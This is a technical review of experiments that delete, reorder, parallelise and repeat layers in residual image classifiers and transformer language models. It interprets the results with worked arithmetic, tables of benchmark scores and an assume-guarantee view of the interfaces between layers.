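### From two layers to many

Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, extend the calculation to n residual layers. If F_i is the update function of layer i, and a factor λ scales every update, the output for an input z is

z + λ Σ F_i(z) + λ² Σ F′_j(z)F_i(z) + …

The first sum is over single layers, so it doesn't depend on their order. The second is over pairs in which layer i comes before layer j, and is the first term that depends on order. Reversing a pair replaces F′_j F_i with F′_i F_j.

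A network with 54 layers has 1,431 pairs of layers. Swapping two neighbours changes the order of one pair, while reversing the layer order changes all of them. Many interactions that are negligible on their own can therefore add up, and a network that tolerates any single swap may still fail when an experimenter shuffles all the layers.

### The first deletion and reordering experiments

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, tested deletion and reordering on image classifiers already trained on CIFAR-10. Their plain network was a 15-layer version of VGG with 128 channels in every layer, so they could remove any layer without causing a dimension mismatch. Their residual network had 110 layers by the usual count, which includes every convolution. Most of these are in 54 residual modules, each of which corresponds to a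 "layer" as this report uses the word.

Deleting any one layer of VGG reduced its accuracy to chance, but deleting one module of the residual network usually made no noticeable difference. The error rose modestly when the deleted module was one of the few that shrink the image grid. A larger residual network with 66 modules gave similar results on ImageNet.

Veit and colleagues then deleted several modules at random. The error rate rose smoothly from about 0.06 in the intact network to around 0.2 after ten deletions. They call this loss of performance slight, though the error rate had roughly tripled. After 20 deletions, performance dropped severely.

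To reorder the network, they swapped randomly chosen pairs of modules with matching dimensions, leaving out those that shrink the grid. They measured the disorder with Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs still in the trained order − reversed pairs) / all pairs

τ is 1 for the trained order and −1 for the complete reverse. If three layers run in the order 2, 1, 3, two pairs keep their order and one does not, so τ is 1/3. Error again rose smoothly as the order became more scrambled.

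Dherin and Munn's expansion suggests a reason. Up to second order, the change in the output is a sum with one term for each reversed pair, and Kendall's tau counts these pairs. The count tracks the size of the change only roughly, because the terms differ in size, some may cancel, and higher-order terms matter when updates are large.

### The ensemble reading

Veit and colleagues explained their results with an "unraveled view" of the network. The signal can go through each residual layer or around it. Two layers, f and g, therefore offer four paths from input to output: around both, through f only, through g only, or through f and then g. With n layers there are 2ⁿ paths. Deleting one layer removes the half that pass through it, whereas deleting a layer from a plain network breaks its only path.

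On this reading, a residual network resembles an ensemble, a committee of separate models whose predictions are averaged. A committee's performance changes smoothly as members leave, and so did the residual network's. Deleting 10 of the 54 modules leaves 2⁴⁴ of the original 2⁵⁴ paths, or about one in a thousand. (The paper gives one in a million, which is an arithmetic slip.)

So few surviving paths might seem too few to keep the error near 0.2, but deletion removes long paths more often than short ones. If d of n modules go, the surviving fraction of the paths that pass through exactly x modules is

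C(n − d, x) / C(n, x)

where C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose x modules from n. After ten deletions this is about 34% for paths through 5 modules, 1.5% for paths through 17 and 0.04% for paths through 27, the average length. Veit and colleagues found that nearly all the gradient during training came from paths of 5 to 17 modules, which make up only 0.45% of the total. They concluded that the short paths do most of the work.

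Counting paths can't explain why some layers matter more than others. Every deletion removes exactly half the paths, yet deleting a module that shrinks the grid did more damage than deleting its neighbours. The paths are also less separate than the members of an ensemble. They share parameters, as Dherin and Munn point out, and their outputs don't simply add up. In the worked example, g contributes 0.242 after f has run. The path through g alone gives g(1) = 0.2, and the path through both gives g(0.1) = 0.002. The remaining 0.04 is the interaction g′(x)f(x), which belongs to neither path. The four paths would add up to the output exactly only if g were linear.

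### The refinement reading

Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, also objected that the ensemble reading does not explain how a layer can work with very different inputs. If each path is a small network of its own, a layer's inputs vary greatly depending on which layers came before it.

Greff and colleagues propose instead that the first layer in a stage, a run of layers between two changes of shape, makes a rough estimate of a set of features, and that the later layers improve the estimate without changing what each activation represents. Deleting a later layer would then give the next one a noisier version of its usual input. Reordering should do limited damage for the same reason, although they allow that a network could depend on a particular order of refinements.

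They formalised this as a condition on the average. If a is an activation at some boundary in a stage and A* is the value it is converging to, the mean of a − A* over many inputs should be zero. In a 50-layer residual network trained on ImageNet, the mean was close to zero in the first three of the four stages. The spread of a − A* also shrank from layer to layer. The shrinking spread is weaker support because A* has to come from the network itself, and a running sum of unrelated updates would also get closer to its own final value as fewer updates remained.

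*Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference* (Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues, 2017) proposes that layers refine the activations by moving them in a direction that lowers the loss. To first order, a layer's update F(h) changes the loss by the dot product of F(h) with the gradient of the loss at h. Training lowers the loss, so it should favour updates that point against this gradient, as if each layer took one step of gradient descent on the activations. The cosine between update and gradient was negative throughout the residual networks tested, and more negative in the upper layers. But it was only about −0.1 in the last layer of a 110-layer network, so most of that layer's update was perpendicular to the gradient.

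A truly iterative procedure would apply the same step repeatedly, and two of their experiments addressed this. In the first, they ran the last layer of the trained 110-layer network 20 extra times, after scaling down its output to stop the activations from exploding. Accuracy on borderline test images rose from 43% to 53%, a gain of roughly five images out of about 51, but the loss on the test set got worse. In the second, they trained a network whose upper layers in each stage all used the same weights. It did worse than an ordinary network of the same depth on both training and test images. Giving each repetition its own normalisation narrowed the gap, with a test error on CIFAR-10 of 6.62%, compared with 6.13% for the ordinary network, which had about three times as many parameters. The layers of a stage may refine the same features, but they do not simply repeat one step.

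The two readings differ over what a layer needs from the layers below it. If the network is an ensemble, a layer's contribution depends little on any one earlier update. If the network refines a shared estimate, each layer needs an input in the stage's common format, which is available at any boundary within the stage. Refinement therefore predicts that the first layer of a stage matters most. Jastrzębski and colleagues found this pattern in a ten-layer network with no change of shape, where deleting the first few layers was catastrophic and deleting most later ones did little harm. The ensemble reading does not explain why the early layers mattered more.

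Only the refinement reading involves something like a contract. It implies that G at one boundary of a stage lies inside A at the next, because activations have the same meaning at both. The deletion results alone can't establish this, since both readings predict that most deletions do little damage.

### Small updates

The small size of most updates is a simpler explanation for much of the tolerance, and it doesn't depend on either reading. In *Multi-level Residual Networks from Dynamical Systems View*, Chang, Meng and colleagues (2017) noted that deleting a layer changes the running sum by exactly that layer's update, so the effect is negligible when the update is small enough. They measured a 110-layer residual network and found that, except in the first layer of each stage, the updates were tiny compared with the activations they were added to. This matches the damage in Jastrzębski and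 colleagues' ten-layer network, where the update from the first layer was up to twice as large as its input.

Chang and colleagues also compared networks of different depths. The average size of an update was roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers, as if deeper networks split the same total change into more steps. Deleting one layer should therefore harm a deeper network less, even if its layers are no more interchangeable than a shallower network's.

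This limits what deletion can reveal about a contract. Suppose the activations at a boundary form a vector of length 10 and the next layer adds an update of length 0.1. Deleting that layer changes the activations by 1%, whether the update was useful or random. The upper layers will still work as long as they are insensitive to a 1% change. In terms of the assume-guarantee rule, A extends at least slightly beyond G in that direction, but we learn almost nothing else about what the upper layers assume.

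A useful control would keep the layer and add a random vector with the same norm as the layer's update. If the random vector does about as much damage as the deletion, the size of the update is enough to explain the network's tolerance. Harmless deletions of layers with large updates would be more interesting, because they would show that the upper layers still work on activations well outside their usual range.

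A small update can still decide the predicted category when two categories have nearly equal scores. Jastrzębski and colleagues found that late layers corrected the predictions for many borderline images, whose classification would flip after a change of less than 10% in probability. These corrections barely change average accuracy.

### Why later updates become relatively small

Addition alone tends to make updates smaller relative to the running sum, called the residual stream. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) argues that if every layer adds an independent update of length 1, the stream has an expected length of about √L after L layers, because the squared lengths add up. The next update is half as long as the stream after 4 layers and an eighth as long after 64. An update perpendicular to the stream would turn it by about 27° after 4 layers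 and 7° after 64.

Most current language models are pre-normalised, which means that each part of a layer rescales its input to a standard size before computing with it, so its update does not automatically grow with the stream. A later layer could learn larger weights to compensate, but Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, note that most training includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Consistent with this, *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) reports that the variance of the stream grew substantially with depth, while the variance of the attention and feed-forward outputs grew only moderately.

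Rescaling also makes later layers less sensitive to changes in the stream, including the updates of earlier layers and the effects of reordering. If the stream vector is eight times as long, a change of a given size is only an eighth as large after rescaling.

Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, argue that pre-normalisation is the root cause of weak late layers. In their analysis, the variance of the residual stream grows at least linearly and at most exponentially with depth. Near the exponential limit, late layers would pass on their input almost unchanged, no matter how many were added. Linear growth would have a much milder effect. The analysis assumes that activations and weights are independent and normally distributed, which is doubtful after training.

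Their controlled experiment is more persuasive. They trained two 130-million-parameter language models that differed only in where normalisation was placed. In the pre-normalised model, the late layers produced very similar activations, and deleting them had little effect. The post-normalised model rescaled the stream after each addition, so the stream could not keep growing, and in this model it was the early layers that could be deleted with little effect. Moving the normalisation therefore changed which layers could be removed.

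Stream growth alone would make relative updates shrink gradually. In Llama 3.1 70B, however, Csordás and colleagues found that relative updates were fairly steady through the first half of the model, dropped sharply near the middle and rose again in the last few layers. The late layers still mattered for the model's predictions despite their small updates.

The evidence on remedies is also mixed. Sun and colleagues multiplied the normalised input of layer l by 1/√l, which slowed the growth of the stream and lowered the training loss. They attribute the improvement to late layers contributing more. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) tried the same change and found no discernible improvement on its three measures of how much the later layers are used. The two results are compatible if the scaling helps training for some other reason.

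As the residual stream grows, neighbouring boundaries also look more alike. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, analyse an ideal case in which all updates have the same statistics and are uncorrelated with each other. The CKA between boundaries l and m, where l < m, is then l/m. Boundaries 31 and 32 therefore have a CKA of 0.97, even though layer 32's update is uncorrelated with all earlier updates.

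Gahtan and colleagues combined these similarities into an "effective depth", which equals the number of layers L if the activations at different boundaries are unrelated and 1 if they are all the same. In the ideal case it is 2L/(L + 1), which is always below 2. Fifteen of the sixteen language models they measured had effective depths 20–44% below this value, mainly because real updates are correlated. They warn against concluding that these models use only one or two of their layers. High similarity between two boundaries also doesn't show that they share a contract, because late in a deep network even an unrelated update would leave the activations similar.

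## Deleting layers from language models

Researchers have reported that some language models keep their multiple-choice scores after a quarter of their layers are deleted, while others lose more than half of their mathematics score after four layers are deleted. The models differ, but so do the researchers' methods of choosing which layers to delete and scoring the result.

### Choices in a deletion experiment

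Deleting a layer from a residual network means setting its update to zero, so researchers also call it zero ablation, skipping or bypassing. Mean ablation instead replaces the update with its average over many inputs. If a layer always adds between 4.9 and 5.1 to one activation, and 5 on average, deletion changes that activation by about 5, whereas mean ablation changes it by at most 0.1. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) point out in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that a network might learn to rely on such average updates. So if deleting a layer harms performance, that doesn't prove the layer was computing anything useful from the particular input.

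The experimenter can delete one layer at a time, restoring it before deleting the next, or delete several together, either consecutive or spread out. Some researchers then fine-tune the shortened model. This is sensible if they want a smaller model, but fine-tuning adapts the remaining layers to each other, so a good score no longer shows that the original upper layers could work with activations from a lower boundary.

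There are five common ways to score the result:

| Measure | Calculation | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | Compares all the next-token probabilities of the intact and modified models | Whether the change was for better or worse |
| Top-token agreement | Share of positions where both models rank the same token first | Changes in probability that leave the same token on top |
| Perplexity | Exponential of the average next-token loss on real text | Failures on a few tokens that matter a lot |
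| Multiple-choice accuracy | Share of questions where the right option scores highest | Damage to anything except the ranking of the options |
| Generated answers | Share of problems where the model writes out a correct solution | Where in the solution an error began |

The KL divergence from the modified model's probabilities q to the intact model's probabilities p is Σ p log(p/q), summed over all tokens in the vocabulary. KL divergence and top-token agreement can rank deletions differently. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and a deletion changes their probabilities from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.49 and 0.51. The top token changes, but the KL divergence is only 0.0008. If another deletion changes the probabilities from 0.90 and 0.10 to 0.55 and 0.45, the top token stays the same, but the KL divergence is 0.29.

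### Deleting or exchanging single layers

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) report the broadest set of single-layer experiments in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*. They deleted each layer in turn and, separately, swapped each pair of adjacent layers, without any fine-tuning. They ran the models on one million tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text. A later revision of the paper covers 16 models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

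"The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs: Stages of Inference?" reports that models kept 72–95% of their original top-token accuracy. In the experiments, "relative accuracy" measures how often a model's top prediction matches the intact model's, not how often it matches the text. Suppose a deletion changes 20 out of 100 predictions. If 8 of those 20 were right before the deletion and 3 are right after it, agreement is 80%, but accuracy falls by only 5 percentage points.

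Deleting or moving the first layer was catastrophic in every model, so the range can't include it. The damaged models spread their predictions over many tokens rather than repeating a single one. Belrose and colleagues had already found that only the first layer was crucial, since deleting any other barely raised perplexity. Swapping the last two layers was similarly destructive in some of Lad and colleagues' models, but the GPT-2 models largely kept their predictions.

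Lad and colleagues suggest that the first layer is an extension of the embedding, the table that turns each token into a vector, and converts these vectors into the form that the rest of the model uses. Without the first layer, the second receives raw embeddings, which it was not trained on. In terms of the assume-guarantee rule, the embeddings lie outside A at boundary 1. Similarly, the first layer of a stage mattered most in the early image classifiers.

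Lad and colleagues swapped adjacent layers, running layer ℓ + 1 before layer ℓ, and compared each swap with a corresponding deletion. For instance, they compared the order 1-2-4-3-5 with 1-2-4-5. In the middle of the models, swapping two layers did less harm than deleting one. They take this as a sign that some of the operations commute (their order makes no difference), but say that more experiments are needed. They are right to be cautious, because this result follows from the arithmetic of residual connections when updates are small, whether or not the layers depend on each other.

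In a further test, Lad and colleagues swapped neighbouring layers in Pythia 1.4B and GPT-2 XL and used cosine similarity to compare the updates from the attention and feed-forward parts before and after the swap. Most parts produced similar updates in their new position. In the first half of the models, the update from a moved feed-forward part also resembled the one normally produced at that position. This second resemblance fell sharply about halfway up, where the feed-forward parts still produced their own usual updates, which were nearly perpendicular to their neighbours'. The models may therefore tolerate swaps for two reasons. Neighbouring layers in the first half seem to do overlapping work, while the feed-forward parts in the second half seem to do different work that depends little on the order. In the second half, attention became more sensitive to position in Pythia but more redundant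 in GPT-2.

### Four proposed stages of inference

Lad and colleagues explain the uneven tolerance by proposing that language models work in four stages. The idea came partly from CKA scores, which showed block-like groups of neighbouring boundaries with similar activations. Gahtan and colleagues showed that CKA tends to be high between neighbouring boundaries of any deep residual network, so Lad and colleagues' measurements inside the layers are more useful evidence.

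They call the earliest stage detokenization. Tokens are often only pieces of words, and the early layers appear to combine the pieces. Attention in these layers went disproportionately to the few tokens just before the current one, and this local focus weakened in later layers. They also compared sequences whose last four tokens formed a single word with sequences where they did not. In Pythia 2.8B, they found an attention head (a unit that selectively takes in information from earlier tokens) that moved information from the earlier pieces of a word to its last piece.

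The next stage is feature engineering, in which the model computes properties of the text before its prediction has narrowed. Lad and colleagues trained probes to tell whether a word such as "bank" had the same meaning in two sentences. Probe accuracy peaked in the middle layers but stayed between roughly 50% and 65% throughout, and guessing would give 50%. They also used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step directly to intermediate activations, to see what the model would predict at each layer boundary. The probabilities remained spread over many tokens through the first half of the model.

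From about the midpoint, these intermediate predictions moved steadily towards the final ones, which Lad and colleagues call prediction ensembling. Over the same layers, the model had more and more "prediction neurons", whose output weights strongly raise the scores of particular tokens. Their density peaked at around 85% of the model's depth. To test whether these neurons work together, the group trained probes on GPT-2 XL to predict whether the next token would end in "-ing". Probes using several prediction neurons did better than probes on any single neuron.

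Residual sharpening is the last stage. In the final layers, "suppression neurons", which lower the scores of particular tokens, outnumber prediction neurons, and the feed-forward updates grow larger. Repeating five consecutive layers from the second half of a model made its predictions more confident, which does not necessarily mean more accurate. This increase in confidence would be expected if those layers remove unlikely candidates.

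The scheme organises many observations, but the deletion results support only part of it. They distinguish the first layer, and sometimes the last, from the layers between. They don't show a boundary between feature engineering and prediction ensembling, since models tolerated the deletion of layers in both stages. Lad and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries are approximate and that one layer can take part in several stages.

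### Removing many layers at once

The logit lens is an extreme form of deletion. It sends the activations at boundary ℓ straight to the output step, skipping every layer above ℓ. Belrose and colleagues found that the lens works reasonably well for GPT-2 but not for several other models. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top prediction was often the input token in more than half of the layers.

The tuned lens inserts a fitted affine map before the output step. This map acts as a stitching layer between two distant boundaries of the same model, and it gave much lower perplexity than the logit lens. In Pythia 12B, a map fitted at one boundary usually worked at nearby boundaries with only a modest increase in loss. The increase tended to be larger where the activations had a different pattern of variances and correlations. Activations at neighbouring boundaries therefore have nearly the same format,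 but the format changes gradually with depth. A layer that can work with activations from one boundary lower may fail on activations from ten boundaries lower.

Researchers who want smaller models remove several layers but keep the top of the network. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, remove one consecutive run of n layers. For each possible starting point, they measure the angle between the activations entering the run and those leaving it:

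d = (1/π) arccos(cos(x_ℓ, x_{ℓ+n}))

They average d over many texts and delete the run of layers with the smallest average. A brief fine-tuning, which they call healing, then repairs some of the damage.

On question-answering benchmarks, the models lost little accuracy until a large share of their layers had been deleted, up to half in some cases. Beyond that point, accuracy on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, fell abruptly towards the level of random guessing. The next-token loss of the healed models rose gradually over the same range, so it showed damage that MMLU missed before the collapse but gave no sign of the collapse itself.

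Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, score layers one at a time. Their score, Block Influence, is

BI = 1 − average of cos(x_{ℓ−1}, x_ℓ)

so a layer that barely turns the activations gets a score near zero. They delete the layers with the lowest scores, without needing to fine-tune. About a quarter of the layers of Llama 2 models could go with a fairly small loss on MMLU.

Both methods select layers by how little they change the direction of the residual stream. This is a reasonable way to guess which deletions will have little effect, although a small update can still change the prediction when the top candidates have similar scores. Block Influence also doesn't measure how layers combine. Two neighbouring layers that each turn the stream by 10° could turn it by up to 20° together or cancel each other out, and their scores would be the same either way.

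### Spacing and generated answers

Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs*, tested multi-layer deletion on tasks where the model has to write out its answer. They compared two kinds of language model. An autoregressive model writes one token after another from left to right. A diffusion language model starts from noise and refines the whole sequence over repeated passes. Their models were:

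- LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model trained from scratch.
- Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an autoregressive model.
- Dream-7B, which began as Qwen2.5 and then received diffusion training.

The group ranked layers by the cosine similarity between input and output, the same idea as Block Influence. They skipped the highest-ranked layers but never two in a row, and did no fine-tuning. These are the percentages of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems:

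| Layers skipped | LLaDA Instruct | Dream Base | Dream Instruct | Qwen2.5 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79% | 74% | 80% | 62% |
| 2 | 75% | 75% | 73% | 51% |
| 4 | 74% | 50% | 14% | 26% |
| 6 | 74% | 16% | 3% | 4% |

Deleting four of Qwen2.5's 28 layers cut its scores on two programming benchmarks by more than half. The MMLU results for Llama 2 suggest far more tolerance for deletion, although the comparison mixes different models, tasks and deletion methods. Scoring the same shortened model on multiple-choice questions and on written solutions would show how much of the gap comes from the task.

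Deleting layers should reduce accuracy more on written solutions than on multiple-choice questions, because a multiple-choice question can depend on one comparison between a few options, while a written solution may need a hundred tokens. If a shortened model agreed with the original on 95% of tokens, independently at each position, it would reproduce a 100-token solution exactly only 0.6% of the time. A solution can still be correct without matching exactly, because many changed tokens only change the wording. But an autoregressive model generates each token based on its earlier output, so one wrong number can make every later step wrong.

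A diffusion model refines the whole sequence over many passes, which may give it more chances to recover. Goel and colleagues instead emphasise that LLaDA's early layers hardly change the direction of its activations, while Dream, which started from an autoregressive model, lacks this long run of similar layers. They conclude that the diffusion objective creates the redundancy. Their evidence is suggestive, but LLaDA is the only diffusion model in the comparison trained from scratch, and it differs from Qwen2.5 in more than its objective.

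The choice of layers made a large difference even within LLaDA. The table shows how much of its original score LLaDA kept on GSM8K and on HumanEval, a programming benchmark:

| Selection of layers | GSM8K, 6 skipped | GSM8K, 8 skipped | HumanEval, 6 skipped | HumanEval, 8 skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most similar, never consecutive | 94% | 94% | 83% | 60% |
| Most similar, consecutive allowed | 95% | 40% | 70% | 8% |
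| Evenly spaced | 87% | 71% | 55% | 30% |
| Random | 77% | 62% | 36% | 21% |

With eight layers skipped, the model retained 94% of its GSM8K score when consecutive skips were not allowed, but only 40% when they were. The latter was worse than skipping layers at random, so low individual scores are a poor guide to which layers can be skipped together. Allowing consecutive skips made no difference on GSM8K with six layers skipped, so Goel and colleagues' description of consecutive skipping as catastrophic is too general.

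The result is consistent with the drift in format found with the tuned lens. When the skipped layers are spread out, each remaining layer receives activations from at most one boundary earlier than usual, along with any error that has built up in the layers below. When several consecutive layers are skipped, the next layer receives activations from several boundaries earlier. However, forbidding consecutive skips also changes which layers are skipped, so spacing may not explain the whole difference.

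GSM8K results also understated the damage. With the same eight layers missing, LLaDA kept 94% of its score on GSM8K but only 60% on HumanEval and 66% on MATH-500, a set of harder mathematics problems. Combining skipping with a caching method that reuses earlier computation reduced the retained GSM8K score to 68%, even with only six layers missing.

Removing attention heads within layers also shows that a model's middle layers can matter for reasoning. In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) scored attention heads by whether pairs of them jointly carried information that neither carried alone. In Qwen3-8B, the high-scoring heads were concentrated in the middle layers. In Gemma3-12B, removing the high-scoring heads first reduced reasoning accuracy the most, removing the low-scoring heads first reduced it the least, and removing heads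 at random fell in between. Lad and colleagues found that deleting middle layers did little damage, but they deleted one layer at a time and mainly scored single next-token predictions on ordinary text.

### Effects on later layers and future tokens

Csordás, Manning and Potts looked past the final score and measured how much a missing layer changes the work of the layers above it. Let u_l be the update that layer l writes in the intact model, and u_l′ the update it writes when an earlier layer s is missing. The relative change is

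‖u_l′ − u_l‖ / ‖u_l‖

A value of 0 means that layer l's update is unchanged, and a value of 1 means that the change is as large as the original update. Repeating the measurement for every pair of layers shows which later computations depend on which earlier ones.

They also separated a layer's effects on the current token from its effects on future ones. They skipped the layer only at positions up to some point in the text and measured the changes only at later positions, which the missing update can affect only through attention. In Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and OLMo 2 models, skipping layers in the second half affected later computation and future predictions much less than skipping layers in the first half, although the late layers do matter for the current token.

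Part of this difference follows from the architecture. In an 80-layer model, a change in layer 70 can reach other tokens only through the attention in the last ten layers, while a change in layer 10 can spread through the next seventy. Still, the result supports the view that the first half of the layers builds information that later tokens reuse, and much of the second half adjusts the current prediction.

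When researchers score a model on fixed text, a late layer's error on one token hardly affects the next, because the text supplies the correct token regardless. When the model writes its own text, the wrong token becomes part of its input, which helps explain why deleting layers causes trouble in written answers.

Zhang and colleagues use two narrower interventions to test what depends on a layer. In the first, they skip the layer only while the model processes the prompt, then measure the effect on the text it generates. In the second, they remove the layer's update from the input of only one later layer, which isolates that layer's direct dependence on the earlier one.

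These measurements show why a preserved score is not evidence that the computation is unchanged. Suppose layer 20 normally raises the score of the correct answer by 2, and layer 25 raises it by 1. If layer 20 is deleted, layer 25 might raise the score by 3 instead of 1, leaving the final prediction unchanged. Researchers call this self-repair, and it is one possible reason that models tolerate deletion. The prediction can also survive without self-repair if the correct answer was more than 2 points ahead.

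In the assume-guarantee rule, A therefore depends on the measure as well as the tolerance. The set of activations on which the upper layers still rank the right option first may be very large. The set on which they produce a correct 100-token solution is probably much smaller, and the set on which every later layer produces nearly its usual update is smaller still. A reported "modest loss" after deleting a layer means that the activations from the lower boundary mostly lie inside one of these sets, but not necessarily inside the others.

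### Deletion during pretraining

A model's tolerance to layer deletion also changes during training. In *Persistent Depth Ordering Amid Shifting Block-Bypass Responses in Language Model Pretraining*, Tao, Cheng and Xie (2026) studied five training checkpoints from each of five models in the OLMo-2, SmolLM2 and Pythia families. At each checkpoint, they bypassed every layer except the first and last, one at a time, and measured how often the top next-token prediction changed. They tested all five models on fixed passages of ordinary text, and three of them on mathematics and code as well.

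The ranking of layers by sensitivity was fairly stable, with a median rank correlation of 0.91 between neighbouring checkpoints and 0.68 between the first and last. The size of the effect was less stable. On ordinary text, the average share of changed predictions rose from 24.3% to 26.7% in OLMo-2 1B but fell from 14.6% to 13.1% in OLMo-2 7B. About a fifth of the layers typically accounted for two thirds of the total change. Within each model, these were largely the same layers for all three kinds of text, so the changes don't just reflect how the model handles one subject.

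A deletion can become more harmful because the missing update has grown or because the layers above have become more sensitive. Tao and colleagues separated these explanations in six training runs of Pythia-160M. They measured the root-mean-square size of the missing update relative to the residual stream. They then rescaled the missing updates from an early and a late checkpoint to the same relative size and compared the resulting changes in the output probabilities, using a symmetric relative of KL divergence:

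| Pythia-160M | Early checkpoint | Final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Top predictions changed by a deletion | 29.0% | 36.9% |
| Size of the missing update relative to the stream | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| Output change after a deletion | 0.072 | 0.122 |
| Output change at matched update size | 0.029 | 0.026 |

Deleting a layer became more harmful during training mainly because the layers' updates grew larger. For perturbations of the same size, the upper layers were on average slightly less sensitive at the end of training than near the start, although they had become more sensitive to the smallest of the four sizes tested and less sensitive to the two largest. The researchers also perturbed the activations in other directions and found that the response depended on direction as well as size. They found no sign of self-repair aimed specifically at the missing update.

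Small updates may not explain this tolerance. In OLMo-2 7B, the average missing update was about 0.39 times the size of the stream, both early and late in training. Yet at the end of training, bypassing a layer changed only about 13% of top predictions on ordinary text. That change to the activations is not negligible, so A seems to extend some distance beyond G in the directions in which deletion moves them. But the average could hide a few large updates among many small ones. Comparing the size of each layer's update with the damage from deleting that layer would settle the question.

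## Reordering, parallelising and repeating the layers of transformers

Deleting a layer tests whether the layers above it still work without its update. Moving a layer also tests whether it can compute a useful update from activations at a different boundary. Replacing another layer with a copy of it tests whether the two layers serve the same function.

Two parts can share a format and still do different jobs. Suppose one routine sorts a list of names and another removes duplicates. Each takes a list and returns a list, and the result is the same whichever runs first. But if a programmer replaces the routine that removes duplicates with another copy of the one that sorts, the duplicates remain.

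### Six ways to run the middle layers

Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, compare layers to painters on an assembly line, each of whom adds a few strokes to a canvas or passes it on. (Qi Sun is not the Sun of *The Curse of Depth*.) They worked mainly with Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, and BERT-Large, an older 24-layer model that reads a whole passage at once. They kept the outer layers in place and changed how a run of middle layers operated. From least to most harmful, the variants were:

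| Variant | What the middle layers do |
|---|---|
| Looped parallel | All run on the same input, and the average of their outputs goes back in as the next input, for three passes |
| Random order | Each runs once, in a shuffled order (results averaged over ten shuffles) |
| Reverse order | Each runs once, from last to first |
| Parallel | All run on the same input once, and the average of their outputs goes on |
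| Skip | None of them runs |
| Middle repeat | Copies of the centre layer run in place of all of them |

The group tested Llama 2 on five benchmarks, rescaled each score so that guessing gives 0 and the intact model gives 1, and took the median. Scores generally fell gradually as more layers were affected, except with middle repeat, where they quickly dropped to the level of guessing.

Shuffling the layers leaves half the pairs of layers in their trained order on average, and reversing the layers leaves none. Shuffling should do less harm than reversing if the damage grows with the number of reversed pairs, as the expansion for residual networks suggests.

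Sun and colleagues didn't fine-tune Llama 2, but the standard evaluation of BERT includes fine-tuning, which lets the layers adapt to their new arrangement, so the Llama 2 results are better evidence about interfaces. In a separate test, they froze BERT and trained only a new output layer, and looped parallel still sometimes beat the intact model.

Mistral 7B behaved much like Llama 2, while Pythia 6.9B was less robust, especially to reordering. Llama 2 models of different sizes, with 32, 40 and 80 layers, lost similar amounts of performance when the same share of their layers was skipped. Fine-tuning the shortened 7B model on science questions helped when fewer than 30% of the layers were missing but hurt when more were missing.

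### What averaging does to the updates

The parallel variant probably does worse than reordering partly because of simple arithmetic. If M layers with updates u_1, …, u_M all run on the same input x, the average of their outputs is

x + (u_1 + … + u_M) / M

Averaging the outputs of M parallel layers divides their total update by M. With 15 layers in parallel, each contributes only a fifteenth of its update, so the result is close to skipping them all. Each further pass through the layers adds an update of about the same size, so roughly M passes bring the total back to its usual size.

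The two functions from the deletion and reordering example, f(x) = 0.1x and g(x) = 0.2x² with x = 1, show the effect:

| How the two layers run | Output |
|---|---|
| Trained order | 1.342 |
| Reverse order | 1.320 |
| Parallel, averaged, one pass | 1.150 |
| Parallel, averaged, two passes | 1.340 |
| Parallel, averaged, three passes | 1.586 |
| Both skipped | 1.000 |

Two passes come closest for two layers. Sun and colleagues found that the best number of passes for Llama 2 was roughly proportional to the number of parallel layers, as this arithmetic predicts. They tried repeated passes for a different reason, which was that some layers might contribute only after others have prepared their input. An experimenter could compare the two explanations by summing the updates instead of averaging them. If one pass with summed updates did as well as several averaged passes, the loops would mainly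 be correcting the size of the update.

### Do the middle layers share a space?

Sun and colleagues conclude that the middle layers share a representation space but perform different operations on it. In terms of the assume-guarantee rule, a shared space means that the guarantee G at one middle boundary lies inside the assumption A at the others. Layers can meet this condition while computing different updates.

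They based this partly on cosine similarity, which showed that activations at different middle boundaries of Llama 2 pointed in similar directions even when many layers separated them. In the 13B model, the boundaries formed four or five groups: the first layer, the next three, the long run of middle layers, and the last one or two.

High cosine similarity can come from the residual connections alone, as high CKA can. If every layer adds an update of length 1, perpendicular to all the others, then for l < m

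cos(x_l, x_m) = √(l/m).

Boundaries 16 and 20 then have a cosine of 0.89, although what the four layers between them added is unrelated to what was there before. This concern also applies to real models. In one of the models in *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, the cosine between an attention part's output and the stream ranged from slightly negative to slightly positive in the middle layers, so most of what these parts added was new.

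In this ideal case similarity fades gradually with distance, which doesn't explain the sharp edges between groups in Llama 2. But a few large updates would create such edges by abruptly changing the stream's direction, and a long run of small updates would create a uniform middle group. The similarity scores may therefore mostly reflect the sizes of the updates.

Sun and colleagues rightly put more weight on performance. The strongest result is that reordering layers hurt performance less than skipping them. If the layers wrote noise when run out of order, skipping them should have worked better. Since running them helped, they must still write something useful when their input comes from a different boundary between layers.

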